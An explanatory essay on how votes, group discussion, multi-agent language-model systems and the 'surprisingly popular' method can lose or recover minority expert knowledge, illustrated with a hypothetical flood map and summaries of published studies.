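# Protecting minority expert knowledge when AI systems aggregate human opinions

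## What is lost when many opinions become one

Aggregation is any procedure that turns many people's judgements into one output. Elections, juries and restaurant ratings all do it, and so does an official who summarises a stack of letters on one page for a minister. The case for pooling judgements is old and fairly strong. The review *Rescuing Collective Wisdom when the Average Group Opinion Is Wrong* (2017) retells its best-known anecdote, Francis Galton's 1907 report on a competition to guess the weight of an ox at a county fair. The guesses ran from below 900 pounds to above 1,500, but their average was 1,198 pounds, one pound more than the ox weighed.

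AI systems now do some of this pooling. They summarise public comments, draft statements for groups, pick remarks to represent a crowd, and learn from large numbers of human ratings what a good answer looks like. One output cannot hold everything that thousands of people wrote, so any such procedure loses something. Most of what is lost is repetition, but sometimes it can include something true and important that only a few contributors know.

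### The flood plan

In a hypothetical example, a town publishes a flood-defence plan with a map of the streets that a severe flood would reach, and asks residents what they think. It receives 5,000 comments. Most commenters assume the map is correct and write about the cost, the building works or the loss of a riverside path. Thirty comments come from hydrologists (scientists who study how water moves over and through land), who all say that the same streets, shown as dry on the map, would flood. The hydrologists are right, but the town does not know it.

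The hydrologists make up 0.6% of the commenters. Their position is a *minority view*, meaning any view that few contributors hold, well founded or not. It is also *minority expert knowledge*, meaning a well-founded judgement that only a small share of contributors hold because they have evidence or skill that the others lack. Not every minority view is expert knowledge. Another thirty residents might write, without evidence, that the town faked the map to push down house prices, and a tally would show the same 0.6% for both groups. Experts can also be in the majority. *Making better decisions in groups* (Bang and Frith, 2017) describes studies of skin and breast cancer diagnosis in which the majority verdict of independent doctors beat the best individual. Everyone in such a group is an expert, and a lone dissenter is probably wrong.

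To tell the hydrologists from the house-price theorists, the town needs an *expertise signal*, meaning any information that helps show whose judgement on a question is reliable. Test results, a track record, credentials and the reasons a person gives can all be expertise signals. Less obviously, so can a person's predictions of what others will answer. These signals vary a lot in quality. Groups often rely on status and confidence, and Bang and Frith warn that confidence can mislead even when nobody means to deceive. For example, a crime victim can sincerely trust her memory of a face and still pick an innocent person out of an identity parade.

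Whether the streets would flood is a *question of fact*, because the right answer does not depend on what people prefer. Whether the town should give up its riverside path for a wall is a *question of value*, a question about what people want or ought to choose, and a hydrologist may have no more authority on it than anyone else. Some philosophers think that questions of value have correct answers too. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out, the mathematics below needs only some standard of correctness that does not depend on the voting itself. Most public decisions involve both kinds of question, and whether experts should get extra weight at all is partly a question of value.

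Something close to the town's situation happened in New York City. When the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) drew new flood maps for the city, the city reviewed them, found errors in the modelling and filed a technical appeal, which FEMA accepted in October 2016. According to a New York City release, officials submitted technical analyses and data during the formal 90-day appeal period. An appeal of that kind is decided on the evidence, however few people submit it, whereas a comment period that ends in a tally depends on how many people take each side.

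### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published the mathematical case for majority voting in 1785. It assumes that a group must choose between two answers, one of which is right, and that each person has the same probability p, above one half, of choosing correctly. It also assumes that people's answers are independent, so knowing whether one person was right gives no clue about the next. The probability that the majority is right then rises toward certainty as the group grows. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, also list simple majority rule and even starting odds between the two answers as background assumptions. They note that when p is 0.8, a group of thirteen is enough for the majority to be right more than 99% of the time.

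If seven people judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 71% of the time. The probability that exactly k of them are right is C(7,k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(7−k), where C(7,k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of seven. The majority is right when k is four, five, six or seven, and the probabilities of those cases, 0.290, 0.261, 0.131 and 0.028, add up to 0.71.

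If each of the seven is instead right only 40% of the time, then by symmetry the majority is right 29% of the time. A larger group would do worse still, because adding people amplifies whatever tendency the individuals have, good or bad. Accuracy below one half is not unusual, even among sensible people. Whenever the evidence that everyone can see happens to point the wrong way, most of them will get the question wrong, and consulting more of them makes a wrong majority more likely.

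### Why equal votes waste knowledge

Condorcet gave everyone the same p. In real groups some people know more than others, and then one vote each is often not the most accurate rule. The economists Nitzan and Paroush addressed this problem in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). If people answer independently, the starting odds are even and the group knows each person's accuracy p, the best rule is to give each vote the weight

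w = ln(p / (1 − p))

and to choose the answer with the greater total. The fraction is the odds that the person is right, and ln is the natural logarithm, so these are log-odds weights.

The formula starts from even odds between yes and no. A yes from someone with 60% accuracy is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if yes is true as if no is true, so it multiplies the odds on yes by 1.5. A no from the same person divides them by 1.5. Because the answers are independent, these factors multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into the total weight of everyone who said yes minus the total weight of everyone who said no. If the result is above zero, yes is more likely. Someone who guesses at random gets a weight of zero. Someone who is wrong more often than right gets a negative weight, so her yes counts as evidence for no.

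Suppose a group has one expert who is right 95% of the time and six other people who are each right 60% of the time. Under majority rule, if the expert is right, at least three of the others must also be right for the majority to be right, which has a probability of 0.821. If she is wrong, at least four of them must be right, which has a probability of 0.544. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.95 × 0.821 + 0.05 × 0.544 = 0.807, or about 81% of the time. If votes are weighted by log-odds instead, the expert's vote has a weight of ln 19, about 2.94, and each of the others has a weight of ln 1.5, about 0.41. The other six total only 2.43, so the group always adopts her answer and is right 95% of the time. Equal votes make this group fourteen percentage points less accurate, even though one of its members has the missing knowledge. With log-odds weights, the expert would outweigh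 even seven such people if they all disagreed with her (2.84), but not eight (3.24).

People who know only a little can still improve a group's decision if their votes are weighted correctly. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, consider a group of five in which two members are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. Majority rule is right 87.7% of the time, slightly less often than one of the best members deciding alone. The optimal weights raise accuracy to 92.7%, because the two strong members decide whenever they agree and the three weaker ones break the tie when they do not.

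Equal votes can also lose nothing, most clearly when all members of a group are equally accurate. In *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2026) worked out when this holds for data labelling, where several workers tag each item and a vote decides the tag. They proved that with two possible tags and equally reliable workers who are better than chance, majority vote is optimal exactly when the share of items belonging under a given tag lies between the workers' error rate and one minus that rate. If workers err 10% of the time, majority vote stops being optimal once the rarer tag covers less than 10% of the items. The log-odds rule also depends on estimates of each person's accuracy, which are hard to get right. When those estimates are poor, equal votes may be the safer choice.

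### Shared errors

If silence in the town is counted as a vote that the map is right, the reading least favourable to the hydrologists, the vote is 4,970 to 30. List (2002) shows in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* that, if Condorcet's assumptions hold, the strength of a majority verdict depends on the absolute margin between the two sides and not on the proportion. A vote of 507 to 493 (a margin of 14) is therefore better evidence than a vote of 12 to 0. With even starting odds and a margin of m, the odds that the majority is right are (p/(1−p)) to the power m, where p is each voter's chance of being right. The town's margin is 4,940, so even if each resident were right only 51% of the time, the odds in favour of the map would be more than 10^85 to one.

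The hydrologists would still be outvoted if each person's vote were weighted by the log-odds of being right. Thirty experts who are each right 95% of the time have a combined weight of about 88, while 4,970 residents who are each right 51% of the time have about 199.

That is far too much certainty to draw from comments about parking and riverside paths, and the error comes from assuming that the residents' opinions are independent. Residents who thought about the question at all relied on the town's map rather than surveying the river themselves, so when the map is wrong, they are all wrong together. *Rescuing Collective Wisdom* makes the same point with a class of schoolchildren who have learned from one textbook which mushrooms to avoid. Asking a few of them is enough to find out what the rest think. Thousands of opinions based on one map amount to roughly one piece of evidence, but a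 count includes it thousands of times.

Keeping people apart does not solve this. A resident who fills in the form alone has influenced nobody, but she has still seen the same map as her neighbours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against assuming that people who don't influence each other make independent mistakes. A secret ballot stops one vote from causing another, but shared evidence, concepts and habits of thought still lead many people to the same mistakes.

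When everyone in a large crowd draws on the same evidence, the crowd's accuracy is limited by how often that evidence is misleading. Dietrich and List (2002) show this for juries in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*. As a jury grows, its majority verdict becomes more likely to match the best reading of the evidence, but the probability that the verdict is true converges only to the probability that the evidence is not misleading. In their example of bad luck, the wind carries an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime, and the jurors may be misled even if they all interpret the hair competently. Similarly, if flood maps are right about a given street 90% of the time, a crowd that relies on nothing else is right about 90% of the time, whether it has 500 members or 5,000.

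Shared information can limit a crowd's accuracy, and it can even make a large crowd less accurate than one of its members. Suppose a rumour is right 55% of the time. Each person follows it with a probability of 60% and otherwise relies on her own independent observation, which is right 80% of the time. One person chosen at random is then right 65% of the time (0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.8). In a very large crowd, the rumour's followers are always the majority, so the more accurate independent observations never change the result of a majority vote, and the crowd is right only 55% of the time. Models of animal groups show the same pattern. According to *Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy*, adding members improves accuracy at first, but accuracy then falls as the shared cue increasingly dominates.

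Shapley and Grofman suggest grouping people who tend to err together into blocs, treating each bloc as a single voter, and applying the log-odds weights to the blocs. They argue that this remains a good approximation as long as the correlations between blocs are small. In the town, the 4,970 residents become one voter who repeats the map. If the map is right 90% of the time (all accuracies here are invented), that voter's weight is ln 9, or about 2.20. The thirty hydrologists may all have read the same technical report, so they need the same treatment. If the report is right 95% of the time, their bloc has a weight of 2.94 and prevails, though only at odds of about two to one. If the report is right only 85% of the time, the weight drops to 1.73 and the map prevails. But if the thirty checked the map separately, using separate data and with 95% accuracy each, their weights add up to about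 88, far more than the map's 2.20. The town therefore most needs to find out how many independent checks the thirty comments are based on and how accurate each check was.

A tally contains none of that. *Majority rules*, a review of how people use majority opinion, lists five things to consider before following a majority: its relative size, its absolute size, the competence of the people in it, their goodwill, and how far their opinions depend on one another. A count gives only the first two, and it leaves out people's reasons. In the town's case, those reasons matter more than the number thirty, because an engineer who reads one clear account of the error can check it.

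### Four kinds of AI aggregation

Most AI systems that pool opinions do not hold a vote, but each still determines how much weight thirty comments out of 5,000 receive. In one kind of system, a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text to process and write language, summarises all the comments in a page or two for officials. That summary may or may not mention the error in the map.

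A second kind produces mediated statements. The model drafts a text that a whole group might endorse and revises it in response to their reactions, which can weaken or remove claims that most members cannot judge. In other systems, an algorithm selects a small set of real comments to represent the whole. If it selected ten in strict proportion to numbers, the hydrologists would be entitled to 0.06 of a place.

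The last kind leaves no document to read. Developers recruit annotators to judge an AI model's outputs, then use those judgements to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how much people would approve of a text. They then train the first model to produce outputs that score highly, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If one annotator in a hundred can see that a fluent answer about flood risk is wrong, developers pool her rating with the other ninety-nine.

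## How group discussion overlooks what one member knows

A vote combines people's conclusions but not the facts behind them. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the example of three people judging a suspect. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows one exonerating fact that the other two do not. Each sees more evidence of guilt than of innocence and votes guilty. Weighting the votes by accuracy or confidence would not change the verdict, because all three votes are the same. But together they know three exonerating facts and only two incriminating ones, so they might have acquitted the suspect if they had shared what they knew.

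Discussion is the obvious remedy because it lets people share facts as well as conclusions. Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied how well groups do this, and researchers have recently given groups of LLMs the same kind of problem.

### Hidden profiles

A *hidden profile* is a group decision problem in which the facts everyone knows favour a worse option, and members can identify the best option only by pooling facts that each of them holds alone. Stasser and Titus (1985) introduced the design in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. University students read descriptions of three fictional candidates for student body president, then met in groups of four to choose one. Each full description had sixteen items, which the experimenters classed as positive, negative or neutral using other students' ratings. Candidate A had eight positive items and four negative ones,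 while B and C each had four positive and four negative, so A was the best candidate on the full evidence.

In some groups every member read everything. In others, the experimenters divided the items among the members. The table leaves out the neutral items.

| Candidate | What the group held in total | What each member read |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 positive, 4 negative | 2 positive, 4 negative |
| B | 4 positive, 4 negative | 4 positive, 1 negative |
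| C | 4 positive, 4 negative | 1 positive, 1 negative |

Each member read a different two of A's good points, so the four together had all eight, but everyone read the same four bad points. For B, everyone read all the good points, and each member read a different bad one. The experimenters also warned participants that other members might have information they lacked.

Of the 18 groups whose members had read everything, 83% chose A. Of the 38 groups with divided information, only 18% did. In 17 of those 38, the experimenters had divided the items slightly differently, so that two members would lean towards B and two towards C. They expected the disagreement to produce a more thorough search, but these groups chose A no more often than the other 21. Discussion mostly strengthened people's initial views. In the groups that received the items in the table, 61% of members preferred B before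 discussion and 75% did afterwards.

Simple arithmetic explains part of this. If each person who knows a fact mentions it with probability r, independently of the others, a fact that n people know comes up with probability 1 − (1 − r)^n. If r is 0.3, a fact that all four members know comes up 76% of the time, and a fact that only one member knows comes up 30% of the time. With the items in the table, the group would hear on average 3.0 of B's good points and 1.2 of its bad ones, but 2.4 of A's good points and 3.0 of its bad ones. B would sound better even if nobody argued unfairly. Stasser and Titus expected a second bias, because people tend to recall and mention facts that support the option they already prefer.

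The town's hydrologists have one advantage over these students because they know they have noticed something important. A hidden profile is harder to solve when nobody realises that a fact matters. One resident may remember where the water stood in an old flood, another may know that a drain is blocked, and a third may have seen new paving upstream. Each may think their fact is too minor to mention, although the three facts together would show that the map is wrong.

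### Which groups do better

Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined the results of 65 hidden-profile studies. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* (Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt, 2024) summarizes their finding that groups with divided information were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups with full information. *I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) gives two correlations from the same analysis. Decision quality correlated at r = 0.56, a large effect, with the amount of unshared information a group brought out, but at only 0.25 with how much the group concentrated its discussion on unshared information. Mentioning a fact at all therefore seems to matter more than spending much of the discussion on it. In *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), an experiment on choosing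 the winner of a teaching award, decision quality likewise depended only on how much unshared information the group discussed.

Some plausible remedies do little. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, most groups chose the inferior option even when members had financial incentives and the same preferences over the options' characteristics. *The Impact of Group Size on the Discovery of Hidden Profiles*, by Tausczik and Huang, reports that moving the discussion online made no significant difference in the 2012 analysis. Larger groups did worse, though nearly all the studies used groups of three to eight. In Tausczik and Huang's own experiment, with online groups of 4 to 32 people, people in medium-sized groups did best. The larger groups shared more facts but had more trouble clearing up misunderstandings. A quarter of the members knew each rare fact in that experiment, compared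 with the hydrologists' 0.6%.

Sharing the facts is not always enough, because people judge a new fact partly by whether it fits what they already think. Nicholson and colleagues cite an estimate that almost half of all groups would fail to solve a hidden profile for this reason, even if members exchanged everything they knew. This may be why it helps to delay stating preferences. In one experiment they describe, 61% of participants who didn't know the others' preferences found the best option, compared with 28% of those who had seen them. Among face-to-face groups, 40% succeeded when members exchanged facts before preferences, compared with 7% when they exchanged preferences first.

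In other experiments, groups also did better when they had to rank every option, when members knew who had information about what, and when the group valued criticism over consensus. Nicholson and colleagues asked groups to imagine that their decision had failed and explain why, which improved information sharing and the decision.

### When a minority persuades the rest

A lone dissenter can have little influence on a group's decision. In 25 of Stasser and Titus's groups, three members initially preferred one candidate and the fourth preferred another. The dissenter's candidate never won. The majority's candidate won in 24 groups, and the remaining group chose a candidate whom nobody had initially preferred. But these groups were choosing a student president, which is a matter of judgement, so a dissenter had no accepted way to prove the others wrong.

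*Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* suggests that groups may overlook less information if they believe their task has a demonstrably correct answer. Sharika and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this. They told participants that only one candidate for a university post was the most suitable and that every attribute counted equally, and 23 of the 44 groups in their analysis found that candidate. However, this comparison is only suggestive because the experiments used different materials.

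The Wason card selection task has an answer that one person can easily prove to another. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and people must decide which cards to turn over to test a rule such as "a card with a vowel has an even number on its back". The right choice is every vowel and every odd number, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Many people miss the odd number. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) analysed 100 human groups that discussed the puzzle by text chat. Only about 11% of the starting answers were right. Discussion raised the members' average accuracy in 41% of the groups and lowered it in 4%. Right answers therefore spread from a low starting point, although these figures do not separate groups in which one member persuaded the rest from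 groups that worked out the answer together.

A minority can also influence a majority by sticking consistently to its position, as Serge Moscovici and his colleagues showed in 1969. Charlan Nemeth argued in 1986 that dissent prompts people to think in more divergent ways. But consistency doesn't prove knowledge, since the residents who think the town faked its map could be just as persistent as the hydrologists. Shao notes that minority influence can end in polarisation rather than accuracy.

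Dissent seems to help with hidden profiles. In *The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups*, Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues had three-person groups choose a candidate for a professorship and tested whether a member who disagreed from the start would make the group consider more unshared facts. Nicholson and colleagues list that experiment among those in which both information exchange and decisions improved. Staged dissent has had more mixed results. When experimenters assigned each member a candidate to argue for, groups discussed more unshared facts but made no better decisions. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions but had more personal conflict.

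### Groups of language models

Developers increasingly have several LLM agents discuss a problem before answering, in the hope that a group will catch what a single agent misses. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested whether such groups pool divided information, using a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks called HiddenBench. In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate people. All of them know that West City, across a bridge, and East Town, through a tunnel, have supplies or shelter ready, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows something the others don't: the first knows that the river is just below the bridge, the second that a dam upstream is about to release water, the third that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that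 a fire has blocked the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves North Hill.

The researchers designed three tasks by hand, adapted five from experiments with people and had the model GPT-4.1 write 200 more. They kept 57 of those, choosing only tasks that GPT-4.1 agents answered correctly at least 80% of the time with all the facts, and at most 20% of the time when the facts were divided among the agents and there was no discussion.

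Across 15 models from four families, single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time, while groups with the facts divided among their members were right only 30.1% of the time after discussion. The agents could use a fact once someone stated it, but they did not consider what others might know but had not mentioned, so they settled early on what they all knew. Larger groups did worse. Neither a model's size nor its accuracy alone reliably predicted how well a group of its agents would do.

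People also fail in this way. On the three handmade tasks, human groups went from 12.5% correct before discussion to 38.5% after it, while people with all the facts reached 60.4%. The figures for GPT-4.1 were 0.8%, 23.3% and 73.3%. Discussion closed about 54% of the gap between initial accuracy and accuracy with all the facts for people, and 31% for the model. Some of the models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, and the scores are weak evidence of how the best models of late 2026 would perform.

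Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, offer a mathematical account of when a correct minority can win over a group of agents. It uses three rates:

- c is the probability that an agent who disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway.
- a is the probability that an agent who conforms in this way then adopts the answer as its own.
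- γ is the net rate at which open disagreement moves agents to the right answer.

When only a few agents are right, their number changes in each round by a factor of about 1 − ca + (1 − c)γ. The second term is the loss from agents who conform and then change their minds, and the third is the gain from open disagreement. The minority grows if the gain is larger than the loss, which happens when c is below

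c* = γ / (γ + a).

For example, if γ is 0.6 and a is 0.5, the threshold c* is about 0.55. The correct minority then grows by 27% a round if agents hide their disagreement 30% of the time, and shrinks by 17% if they hide it 70% of the time. The minority can grow only if agents who reconsider are more likely to reach the right answer than the wrong one. Otherwise γ is zero or negative, and speaking up does not help. This may be one reason why dissenters do better when they can prove their answer than when they can only offer an opinion.

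Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine LLMs by comparing agents' public statements with their answers to private queries. As the formula predicts, discussion helped less the further a group was above its threshold. Agents conformed less when told to answer honestly and more when told to value cohesion. Models that reason step by step before answering often stated their dissent, but they also adopted the majority's answer more readily in private, and discussion helped them more when the researchers switched the reasoning off. The agents could exchange only a recommendation and at most one clue per round, so the experiment did not test the effect of longer arguments.

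A different remedy is to control who speaks. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, built a system that monitors a discussion and asks either the agent who has spoken least to offer new evidence or the agent who disagrees most to explain why. It improved accuracy over fixed turn-taking on tasks like those in HiddenBench. Researchers have also tried using an LLM to facilitate discussion in human groups, which is closer to what an AI mediator does (*Bringing Everyone to the Table*, 2025).

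### Simulated participants

Some researchers give each LLM agent a person's background or opinions and treat its answers as evidence of what people would say. A town could be tempted to consult simulated residents because they are cheaper and quicker to reach than real ones. The simulation would need to preserve disagreement as well as average opinion.

Shao tested this by replaying the 100 human discussions of the Wason task with agents. Each agent started with the answer one real participant had given before the discussion, but did not see the discussion itself. The agents ran on one DeepSeek model in two modes, ordinary chat and reasoning. Full consensus means every member of a group ended with the same answer, right or wrong.

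| Outcome | People | Agents, chat mode | Agents, reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full consensus, all 100 groups | 24.0% | 86.0% | 96.0% |
| Full consensus, 45 groups where everyone spoke | 51.1% | 85.2% | 95.6% |
| Agreed on the right answer, all groups | 11.0% | 54.0% | 84.0% |
| Agreed on a wrong answer, all groups | 13.0% | 32.0% | 12.0% |
| Agreed on the right answer, relabelled cards | not tested | 36.7% | 24.7% |
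| Agreed on a wrong answer, relabelled cards | not tested | 43.3% | 74.0% |

The first row exaggerates the difference, because about a fifth of the people never posted, and one silent member with an old answer is enough to break a consensus. The 45 groups in which everyone spoke give a fairer comparison, and the gap there is still 34 percentage points in chat mode and 44 in reasoning mode. Shao chose that comparison after seeing the data, whereas the preregistered test covered all 100 groups. A third comparison, based on the answers people submitted in 98 groups, gave nearly the same gaps as the 45-group comparison.

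In reasoning mode, the agents usually agreed on the right answer to the original puzzle, which they may have known from training. Shao therefore replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern" but kept the logic the same. The agents agreed slightly more often, in 98.7% of groups, but 74.0% of the groups now agreed on a wrong answer. The new rule is less natural, which may have made the puzzle harder, but the result shows that near-unanimity among agents is poor evidence that they are right.

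In another test, letting chat-mode agents see each other's messages raised the share of groups that agreed on a wrong answer from 4.7% to 32.0%. In reasoning mode, agents reached the same answer in 91.0% of groups even without seeing any messages. Agents that run on the same model can share its errors before they communicate.

The Wason result suggests that estimates of public opinion from simulated participants are biased towards agreement, because the agents understated how much disagreement would remain. Averaging over more simulated groups would not remove that bias. A simulated public could therefore make people with a minority view look rarer, or easier to persuade, than they really are. Simulated residents also cannot survey the river, so the hydrologists' evidence would be missing from the simulation unless the town had already given it to one of them.

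It is unclear how far this applies beyond one puzzle. Shao repeated the main test with only one other model, Qwen3-14B, which reached full consensus in 65.7% of the 100 groups. By contrast, in a small exploratory replay of a classroom discussion about the ethics of AI-assisted hiring, with 20 people in five groups, the agents changed their starting opinions less than the students had. If that pattern holds more widely, simulations of residents might show too little disagreement about whether the flood map is right and too much about whether to give up the riverside path, so no single correction would fix both.

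## Finding a correct minority by asking people to predict others' answers

The hydrologists know that the map is wrong and that hardly anyone else in the town will have noticed. A vote doesn't use the second fact, but it could if the form also asked each person for a *meta-prediction*, an estimate of how other contributors will answer.

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) propose a voting method in which everyone answers a question and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The organiser then picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted, even if it is not the most popular one. The organiser needs no test scores, credentials or track records, and can use the method on a single question.

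### Philadelphia and Columbia

Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania, but most people say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is, probably because they know it as a large, historic city in that state. When Prelec and colleagues asked people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) this question and had them predict how others would answer, those who said yes expected almost everyone to agree, while those who said no expected to be outnumbered. The average predicted share of "yes" answers was therefore higher than the actual share, which made "no" the surprisingly popular answer.

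To show why this works, the researchers built a simple model of the Philadelphia question and a matching model of a question that the majority gets right. The second question asks whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. In each model, people know the initial probability that "yes" is correct and how the vote would split if "yes" were correct and if "no" were, but they don't know which answer is correct. Each person treats her own opinion as further evidence and updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability.

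| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability of "yes" | 7/12 | 1/3 |
| Share voting yes if "yes" is true | 20/21 | 2/3 |
| Share voting yes if "no" is true | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Actual share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Yes voters' confidence that they are right | 67% | 67% |
| No voters' confidence that they are right | 83% | 83% |
| Yes voters' prediction of the yes vote | 86% | 50% |
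| No voters' prediction of the yes vote | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No (right) | Yes (right) |

On the Philadelphia question, the chance that "yes" is true and a given person votes yes is 7/12 × 20/21, or 0.556. The chance that "no" is true and that person still votes yes is 5/12 × 2/3, or 0.278. A yes voter's confidence in "yes" is therefore 0.556 / (0.556 + 0.278), or two thirds. To predict the vote, she weights the yes share expected under each answer by her confidence in that answer: 2/3 × 95% + 1/3 × 67% = 86%. The same calculation with a no voter's confidence gives 71%. Two thirds of the people predict 86% and one third predict 71%, so the average prediction is 81%. Only 67% vote yes, which is less than predicted, so "no" wins. On the Columbia question, 67% also vote yes, but the average prediction is 42%, so "yes"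 wins.

The votes and confidences in the two models are identical, but the right answers differ. Any rule that uses only votes and confidences must therefore give the same answer to both questions and get one of them wrong. Weighting each vote in proportion to its confidence gives "yes" both times. Picking the answer whose supporters are more confident on average gives "no" both times, as does converting the confidences into log-odds weights. Prelec and colleagues prove the general result: for any pattern of votes and confidences, and any possible answer, some set of starting probabilities and vote splits would produce that pattern with that answer being correct.

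The people in these models reason perfectly and report honestly, so the error comes from what the organiser asks them. With real people, weighting by confidence can fail for a simpler reason. In the MIT data on Philadelphia, yes voters and no voters were about equally confident, so the weighting left the wrong majority in place.

### Why the right answer beats its prediction

The proof for two-answer questions has two steps. First, if votes reflect evidence at all, an answer gets a higher share of the vote when it is true than when it is false. Second, nobody is sure whether the answer is true, so each person's prediction is an average of the higher and lower shares. The right answer gets the higher share. No prediction can exceed that share, and anyone with any doubt predicts less, so on average people underestimate the vote for the right answer.

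The method assumes a very large crowd of people who share the same background evidence and know how opinion would divide if either answer were correct. Real people don't reason like this, but some departures from these assumptions do little harm. If people predict the split only for the answer they think is more likely to be correct, the result is the same. If some find the task too hard and write 50%, they pull the outcome back towards the majority answer.

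Even in theory, the result can be only as good as the crowd's evidence, as with a jury's verdict. Prelec and colleagues suggest making this limit explicit by asking which answer is more likely given current evidence.

### Tests on questions with known answers

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items. Three university groups judged whether the most populous city in each of the 50 US states was the state's capital. Online workers answered 80 general-knowledge questions, and 25 dermatologists classified pictures of skin lesions as benign or malignant. Art professionals and MIT graduate students with no training in art estimated the prices of 90 artworks.

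Overall, the surprisingly popular method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. On the items where respondents also reported their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote and 22.2% fewer than choosing the answer whose supporters were most confident, though the second difference was not statistically significant.

The gains varied a lot between topics. The method made 48% fewer errors than majority vote on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge. One reason is that the online workers rarely predicted a lopsided vote. Their average prediction fell between 40% and 60% on 81% of the general-knowledge questions, compared with 22% of the items in the other studies. If everyone predicts an even split, the surprisingly popular answer is the majority's answer. The state capital questions may also have suited the method unusually well, because every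 question named the state's biggest city, which gave people who did not know the capital the same reason to say yes.

The art study shows what predictions add when experts share a sensible assumption. Respondents judged whether a work was worth more than $30,000. Professionals know that most works are not, so they have good reason to guess low when they see an unfamiliar painting. When a work was worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of calling it expensive, but a majority of the professional panel did so only 10% of the time. The vote counted the same fact, that expensive works are rare, once for every person who knew it.

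Predictions correct for this by lowering the share of votes that the less expected answer needs. Call that share v. Suppose the people who give the answer predict on average that a share a will agree with them, and everyone else predicts that a share b will give it. The answer is surprisingly popular if v is greater than a × v + b × (1 − v), which is the same as

v > b / (1 − a + b).

Professionals who called a work expensive predicted, on average, that 53% of their peers would do so, and those who called it cheap predicted 14%. Putting those figures into the formula gives a threshold of 0.14 / 0.61, or 23%. The students' figures, 46% and 22%, give 29%. Prelec and colleagues similarly report that the method cut the share needed for a verdict of "expensive" from 50% to about 25%.

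### Forecasting

Some people already know the state capitals, but nobody knows who will win next week's match, so a minority of forecasters can at best have better evidence. *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) compared the method with majority vote and confidence weighting in three studies. Students predicted 216 American football games, online workers predicted 110 races in the 2018 US midterm elections, and a group recruited mainly from online forums for basketball fans and sports bettors predicted 465 basketball games. Participants also took a knowledge quiz, and the researchers labelled the top scorers in the first two studies "tested experts".

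| Share of outcomes predicted correctly | Majority vote | Confidence-weighted vote | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football, everyone | 53.9% | 55.6% | 51.4% |
| Football, tested experts | 59.0% | 59.7% | 60.2% |
| Elections, everyone | 79.1% | 79.6% | 80.0% |
| Elections, self-declared experts | 77.3% | 76.4% | 71.8% |
| Elections, tested experts | 79.6% | 80.0% | 82.7% |
| Basketball, everyone | 65.9% | 65.5% | 67.3% |

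The method came first in both groups of tested experts and among the basketball followers, but only by small margins. If a tie counts as half a correct prediction, the method correctly predicted 2.5 more football games, 3.5 more elections and 6.5 more basketball games than majority vote did. The forecasting website FiveThirtyEight, which used statistical models, beat all of these crowds.

Among the 32 people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable about politics, the method did clearly worse than majority vote, getting six fewer of the 110 races right. An earlier football study by Lee and colleagues also relied on self-declared experts, and the method lost to majority vote there too, although it beat many media commentators. The reason is unclear. Rutchick and colleagues argue that the method should work best with people who know both their subject and what others know about it, and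 a high opinion of one's own knowledge may be a poor guide to either. The election quiz was easy enough that 116 of the 309 participants got full marks, but choosing people by quiz score still worked better than relying on their self-ratings.

The football result for the full sample is limited evidence about the method, because individual students were right only 52.8% of the time, and a crowd that barely beats chance may contain little hidden knowledge for any method to find. Neither the students nor the online workers had any incentive to predict the outcomes or each other's answers accurately.

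### Dishonest predictions and the Bayesian truth serum

Unlike an ordinary vote, this method also lets people manipulate the result by lying about how they expect others to answer. Someone who wants an answer to win can predict that almost nobody will choose it. If 10% of respondents cut their prediction for a favoured answer from 60% to zero, the average prediction falls by six points, which is enough in a close contest to make that answer surprisingly popular.

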